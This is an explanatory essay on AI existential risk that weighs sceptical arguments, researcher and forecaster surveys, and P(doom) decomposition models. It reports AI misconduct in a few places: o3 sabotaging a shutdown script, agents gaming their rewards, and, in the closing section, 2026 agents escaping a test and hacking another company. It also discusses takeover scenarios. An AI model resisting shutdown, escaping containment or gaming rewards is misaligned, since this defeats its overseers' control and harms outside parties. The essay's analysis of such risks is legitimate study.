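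But Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to resist shutdown doesn't depend on instincts. In Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. Some evidence supports the argument. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. This weakens LeCun's claim, though disabling a script is much less extreme than trying to rule the world.

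LeCun also argues that AI assistants will protect people even if some AI systems turn hostile. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk. On the podcast, LeCun said that everyone will have an assistant at least as clever as any system trying to manipulate them, and that it will block such attacks as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

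The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, another guest, compared keeping a superintelligence safe for ever to keeping the most complex program ever written free of bugs for a century. According to Koçak and colleagues, he and LeCun agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Spam filters got better because their early failures did little harm, and LeCun's defences could improve in the same way if the early failures of advanced AI are also small. But the assistants meant to solve the problem of untrustworthy AI would themselves have to be trustworthy.

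### From seeking power to taking over

Philosophers call Bostrom's idea instrumental convergence, because it implies that agents with very different goals would seek the same things, such as power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Agents with a wide range of goals are therefore likely to pursue power.
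- They are likely to pursue so much of it that they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Misalignment alone isn't enough either, since an AI system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless.

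AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goals. When researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) goes further and argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value human survival.

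Someone can understand morality without caring about it, though. A fraudster, for example, understands honesty well enough to fake it. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, works by counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in any of four places, and it values each of these five outcomes differently. If we shuffle the values among the outcomes in every possible way, shutting down is best in only one-fifth of the cases. The theorem extends this idea to more complicated environments, where at least as many shuffles favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer.

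Thorstad objects that this is weak evidence of the values an agent will have. A man who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but that doesn't give him a 75% chance of wanting to commit one. The counting would also support implausible conclusions. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of 20 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. There are now 24 outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland in 20 out of 24 shuffles. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever.

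These objections leave a gap in the argument for catastrophe, because nobody has shown that AI systems would care so little about people. But the objections don't show that such systems are unlikely. An AI system's values depend on its training, and researchers still can't reliably check what values the training has produced.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue that even a hostile superintelligence would find it very hard to kill everyone. One species usually drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and AI does none of these to us. AI also depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so it would destroy itself by killing us unless machines did all this work. People could stop at any step towards that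 level of automation, and they could also halt any plan to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

Machines still can't run an economy by themselves in 2026, so this argument holds for now. But their dependence on people protects us only until they can, and a hostile system could cooperate until then. The argument also applies only to extinction, not to unrecoverable dystopia, because a system could depend on people and still control them, as farmers do with cattle.

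Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that any checkpoint would work once superintelligence exists. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it. Checkpoints before that stage are more promising. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one", and the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI experiments was an attempt to use such a checkpoint. But in a race, each developer expects its rivals to continue even if it stops.

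People may also disagree about whether they have reached a checkpoint, which Richards and colleagues describe as a red flag that would show when the danger deserves more attention. Franzen still isn't worried about extinction, though he reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei's warning is a prediction, so it doesn't show that the sceptics were wrong, but if they don't count it as a red flag, they need to say what they would count.

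### Intelligence is not power

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, ranks five ways AI might kill us all in an article that Information Age republished in September 2026. In one of them, Bostrom's famous example, a superintelligence turns the whole planet into paperclips. Walsh objects that intelligence is not the same as power. He argues that the system would need planning permission for its factories, and that campaigners would fight it in court and block the bulldozers.

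Clever people often fail to get their way, so this objection is fair for an AI that works alone and in the open. It is less convincing if the AI works through people who already have power, for instance by making a company rich or advising a government.

Walsh takes engineered viruses more seriously. He notes that Stanford researchers had just used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory then made. He is reassured that viruses which spread easily tend to be less deadly, but there are exceptions. Smallpox spread easily and killed about three in ten of the people it infected. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but slowly enough that they can pass it on for years. Killing everyone would still be extremely hard. The Stanford work makes an engineered pandemic easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that anyone could make one that deadly.

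Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that the hazard in such scenarios is the virus or the nuclear weapon, not AI. If a supervirus is possible, someone might design it without AI a little later, so governments should spend more on public health and disarmament. That is good advice whether or not AI is dangerous. But if AI brings the virus forward from 2060 to 2030, people have 30 fewer years to prepare, and if AI also makes the virus cheaper to design, many more people could try.

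Walsh thinks the most likely scenario on his list is that humans destroy themselves with AI's help. In this scenario, AI takes jobs, spreads misinformation and divides people until society breaks down and can no longer support human life at any scale. He concludes that people should be worried, but not too worried. Yet such a collapse, if permanent, would be an existential catastrophe. Walsh ranks the scenarios without giving probabilities, so we don't know how likely he thinks any of them is.

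### Numbers without a method

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on anyone's P(doom), because no forecaster can justify theirs to a sceptic.

Most estimates of risk, like an insurer's, come from records of similar past cases, which are called a reference class. Forecasters have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

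There is no theory of AI that can make up for the lack of past catastrophes, as there is for asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

A forecaster might instead ask for trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that a record says little about rare events anyway. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the higher score:

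1. The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are 1 in 100 of the events in the example.
2. On those events, the better forecaster gains roughly 0.01 points on average. Over all events, the gain is about 0.0001 points (0.01 × 0.01).
3. Luck changes each score by about 0.3 points. Over N forecasts, it changes the average by about 0.3/√N, which doesn't fall to 0.0001 until N is about ten million. To be confident of the result, we need several times more.

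The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Checking one forecaster's predictions against outcomes takes far fewer. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate ones would give this result only 5% of the time. So people can test forecasts of rare events if they have enough similar cases. They have none for extinction, so the objection again depends on the missing reference class.

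Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens. Policymakers may not know how to interpret these estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%.

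A reader commenting on the essay adds that climate scientists can estimate what will happen if nobody cuts emissions, but AI has no similar baseline because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A government therefore can't use a P(doom) to work out how much its own policy would reduce the risk, which is what it needs to know.

### Unknown is not zero

Not knowing whether the risk is 1% or one in a million is no reason to assume it is one in a million. A government that ignores the danger is also making a choice. In the invented example from the first section, a long delay to AI caused 50 million deaths and was worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.6 percentage points. Someone who rejects that delay because of its death toll is implicitly estimating, perhaps correctly, that it would lower the risk by less than that.

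Dismissing the danger altogether takes even more confidence. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that AI can't cause extinction, but accepts that the risk is 10% if he is wrong. His overall probability of extinction is then 0.5% (0.05 × 0.1), which implies 41 million expected deaths. To lower it to one in a million, he would have to be 99.999% sure.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it needs to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers had no large trials, but their rough estimate was much closer to this rate than the managers' target. However, they knew the shuttle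 well, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Price thinks the burden lies with those who dismiss the danger. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that an emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing a real heart attack, whereas a court would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one. Price treats a warning about AI like a chest pain, which suits a decision to study the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a restriction on AI like a conviction, which suits a decision to halt AI.

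Narayanan and Kapoor don't always follow their own advice about uncertainty. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but another reader asked how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities can help policymakers even when an event is unique. One benefit, according to a summary of the post, is that they let others see who has been right about AI's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI's progress, so the disagreement is mainly about forecasting extinction.

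### Resilience instead of forecasts

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades. Laboratories may invent new methods quickly, but hospitals, companies and governments are slow to adopt them. The essay recommends making society more resilient, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. Such measures are useful even if the risk of extinction is negligible. The essay also opposes confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a fault in one widely used system could then affect everyone.

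Resilience usually means recovering from harm, but nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. Resilience can help only by stopping smaller harms from growing into one, so it works best if disaster develops slowly.

Recent progress has weakened some sceptical claims more than others. In 2023 Richards and colleagues described AI as easily fooled and prone to miss logical steps. Information Age reports that AI has since solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics. This doesn't refute *AI as Normal Technology*, because a laboratory breakthrough is little evidence of how quickly hospitals will use AI. But slow adoption offers little protection against a system that escapes from a laboratory, which could act before anyone adopted it.

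### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Other critics object to the warnings themselves. Richards and colleagues argue that attention to extinction leaves less for harms AI is already causing, such as mass surveillance and biased decisions. Governments can pass only so many laws, they say, and researchers can study only so many problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people are distracted in this way. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 3,000 Americans and Britons in the second and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with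 the control group. The last column adjusts for the large number of effects tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
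| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the 0.42-point fall suggests distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget other problems, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a parliament with time for one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

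Swoboda and colleagues look at politics and find little sign of distraction. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the governor's decisions are public record. A few examples can't rule out distraction elsewhere, and the paper accepts that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

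Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that the public responds more to nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Franzen reports a poll, dated the day after Coxon resigned, in which 64% of respondents thought AI likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually and 80% expected extensive job losses. Critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI, but the result again suggests people can worry about both.

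### Company interests and bad rules

Some sceptics think that fear of extinction helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful. Benthall notes that the latest warnings came when the companies were about to sell shares to the public. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who said the company's contracts stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to spread alarm would be unlikely to do that. Sceptics have interests too. Andreessen invests in AI companies, LeCun worked for Meta for many years, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

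Regulation could do harm even if everyone who supports it means well. Rules against releasing AI models openly might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but they might also make it harder for outsiders to examine the models and for small companies to compete with large ones. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, the rules would have done this harm for nothing.

This is a good reason to reject some rules but not others. Richards and colleagues want to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which would protect people from a faulty system as well as a superintelligent one. They also support research on detecting manipulation by AI and giving AI a sense of ethics. They object only to making extinction from AI a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, so they would fund some of the same research as people who fear extinction, but for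 different reasons.

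## How likely is catastrophe? Surveys, forecasts and recent incidents

Researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate the probability of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can justify such an estimate. They repeated this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), adding that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. Even so, someone deciding what to do about AI will want to know whether Hubinger's figure is unusual, who gives lower ones, and why the estimates differ.

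### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. One group estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another group, asked only about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

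AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

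The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can jump when only a few answers change. If 49% of researchers had answered 10% or more, instead of 51%, the median would have been below 10%. The mean isn't prone to such jumps, and it rose by only about two percentage points. It is well above the median in both surveys because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who considers every researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean in an expected-value calculation, which makes the risk about 18%.

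In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers thought that superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 0.33) therefore held both views. Among those who thought a bad outcome more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers take both utopia and catastrophe seriously, and differ mainly in how likely they think each is.

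A smaller survey of 103 researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, found similarly mixed views. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, 19.4% expected it to be somewhat bad, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad.

A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help people spread false information, but only 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

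### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, got much lower estimates from a tournament it held in 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They exchanged arguments for several months and could revise their forecasts. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert with 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

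In 2023 the institute tried to find out why such gaps persist. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical study and debate the question for eight weeks. Hardly anyone changed their estimates much. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The sceptics thought that a claim as extraordinary as extinction needed much stronger evidence, and they expected powerful AI to change the world more slowly. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, so part of their disagreement about this century was about timing.

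The participants also looked for a possible event before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the two groups. Their best candidate was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They forecast that even this would close only a small part of the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm, even if they consider extinction very unlikely.

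In reports of such surveys, "catastrophe" often means something far smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds and judged that, without new safeguards, 18 had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, about 0.012% of humanity, or cost more than $100 billion. The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) put the chance that superintelligence turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three, but a "bad" outcome could also fall well short of extinction.

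The two recent panels' estimates are also hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Yet the institute's experts gave only a 62% chance, over 25 years, to an event that could be much smaller. The 18 risks surely overlap, which makes 85% too high, and some, such as rising inequality, would do their damage gradually instead of in one event. But the mismatch is a good reason not to put much trust in either panel's exact figures.

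### Who answers, and what they are asked

Only 10% of the 19,874 researchers whom AI Impacts invited answered its 2024 survey, compared with about 15% the year before. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. If every nonrespondent in 2024 thought the probability of catastrophe was zero, the overall median would be zero, but the mean would still be about 1.8% (10% of the respondents' mean of 18.3%). The true mean is presumably higher, since some nonrespondents must have been worried or simply busy. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

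The wording of the survey questions may also influence the answers. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that four versions of the question produced similar results. But all four mention extinction, so comparing them can't test this objection.

The format of the answer may matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college-educated members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. Another group saw the odds of some very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was about 1 in 30 million. Most of these people had probably never thought about the question before, so researchers' answers may depend less on the format. Still, 1%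 looks very small on a scale from 0 to 100, although a 1% chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths.

Researchers' answers also depend on wording, at least when they forecast dates. In 2024 they thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. The survey team couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap between two such similar questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers instead of reporting only one.

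The table shows how much the median depends on who is answering.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 10% |
| 59 people at a 2026 summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
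| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or similar disempowerment from unimpeded AI | 40–60% |

People who attend a talk on AI risk are likely to be worried already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this as one likely reason for the Harvard audience's mean of 50.5%. The audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and the question was about unimpeded AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar selection effect among AI researchers.

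*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably includes reports of the surveys, so the models may just be repeating what people have said.

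### How good were earlier forecasts?

Some short-term forecasts about AI can already be checked, unlike those for 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who are usually trusted for their track record, were further off.

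In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI again did better on such tests than most forecasters had expected in the near term. AI researchers have also kept bringing their forecasts forward. The year by which they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

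This doesn't show that the people most worried about extinction are right. In the tournament, people who made better short-term forecasts didn't give noticeably higher or lower estimates of existential risk. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about how much those scores mean.

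Faster progress is a good reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but much weaker evidence of what superintelligence would do. It may still raise someone's P(doom), because researchers would have less time to solve the alignment problem.

### Why individual estimates are hard to compare

The best-known estimates of the chance of catastrophe come from individuals and range from almost zero to almost certain. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some recent ones, including those of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

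| Person | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | 2024 | "Doom" | None given | None given |
| Toby Ord | 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | People respond to the danger as he expects |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None given |
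| Dario Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | 2026 | Human extinction | None given | Someone creates superintelligence |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | September 2026 | Human extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Undated | Everyone dies | None given | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods |

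Some of these people plainly disagree. LeCun thinks AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called his 2025 book with Nate Soares *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But other estimates may differ because people were answering different questions.

Ord and Hubinger both gave figures of around 10%, but spread evenly over time, Ord's is about 0.1% per year and Hubinger's is at least 1%.

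Irving's 50% applies only if someone creates superintelligence, so it may not be more pessimistic than Hubinger's 10%. If Irving saw a 20% chance of superintelligence in the next ten years, and expected any extinction to follow soon afterwards, his figure for the decade would also be 10%. Williams's figure applies only if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. If he were 90% sure that someone would, and that this would remove the danger, his overall probability for the three years would be 7%.

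A P(doom) figure also depends on which outcome it measures. In 2023 Christiano published several estimates at once, including a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within those ten years. A newspaper could have quoted any of these as his P(doom). He has since become more worried about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

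People also differ in how much they defer to others. In 2024 Hinton said he personally judged the risk to be above 50%, but lowered his estimate to 10–20% because other well-informed people were less worried. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

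Some forecasts already include the effect of people trying to prevent disaster. A reader commenting on Hanania's article notes that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates are no argument against restricting it, just as a town that expects few fire deaths because it has a good fire brigade has no reason to close the fire station.

### Four ways to survive

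Instead of asking for a single number, we can build one from parts. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

1. Technical obstacles prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
3. AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
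4. Its goals would lead it to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect the danger and disable it.

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who puts each chance at 20% gets 0.16%, and a pessimist who puts each at 90% gets 66%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each story can therefore lead to very different estimates of P(doom).

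Each probability has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. If researchers have tried and failed to give AI safe goals, they probably don't understand the system well, which would also make it harder to notice what it is planning. Suppose this raises the chance that the fourth story fails from 50% to 80%. The probability that all four fail then rises from 6.25% to 10% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8).

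The result also depends on how many stories people think of. For example, a hostile AI might destroy civilisation but miss some people in remote places. Adding this as a fifth story, with a 50% chance of failing, halves the probability of extinction to about 3%. It wouldn't lower the probability of existential catastrophe if the survivors could never recover. The method is most useful for finding out where people disagree, since two people who both say 6% may be relying on different stories.

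### Most possible worlds may be fairly safe

Other estimates multiply the steps that lead to catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI that can plan and act becomes possible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
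| A safe version is much harder to build than an attractive but unsafe one | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Alex Bates argues in *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) that giving a single number for each step hides how unsure people are about it. He collected estimates for Carlsmith's steps from people who follow the debate, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each step. Each run represented a world we might be living in. A few of these worlds were extremely dangerous, but most were fairly safe, and Bates concluded that the risk in our own world was more likely than not below 3%.

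A simpler example shows why. Suppose that catastrophe requires three steps, and that each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, but we don't know which. There are eight equally likely worlds:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Number of worlds | Risk of catastrophe in each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 1% in half of the worlds, but the average over all eight is 12.5%, the same as if each step had a 50% chance (0.5³). Someone who doesn't know which world is ours has to use the average to calculate expected losses, because ours may be the very dangerous one. Bates's analysis therefore doesn't reduce the expected loss.

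It does make research more valuable. Nearly three-quarters of the average risk in the example comes from one of the eight worlds. If a test could identify that world in time, people could choose not to build superintelligence there and still build it in the other seven, which would cut the average risk from 12.5% to 3.4%.

The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes all three steps 90% likely or all three 10% likely, and the two cases are equally probable. The risk is then 72.9% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, an average of 36.5%. Uncertainty can make the danger look much larger or much smaller, depending on whether the same unknown fact affects several steps.

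### What the 2026 incidents tell us

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026). Insider.gr, summarising a Bloomberg article (2026), reports that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

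It is a long way from such an incident to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out one possible path:

1. An AI system fails, or someone misuses it.
2. This has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation.
6. Humanity fails to recover.

They stress that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole path. The incidents are good evidence that the first step can happen, and some evidence for the second, since the agents broke into a real company. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the remaining steps. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and moved to contain them about a week after it ended. Far more capable agents might be much harder to find and stop, but we can't infer how much harder from these incidents.

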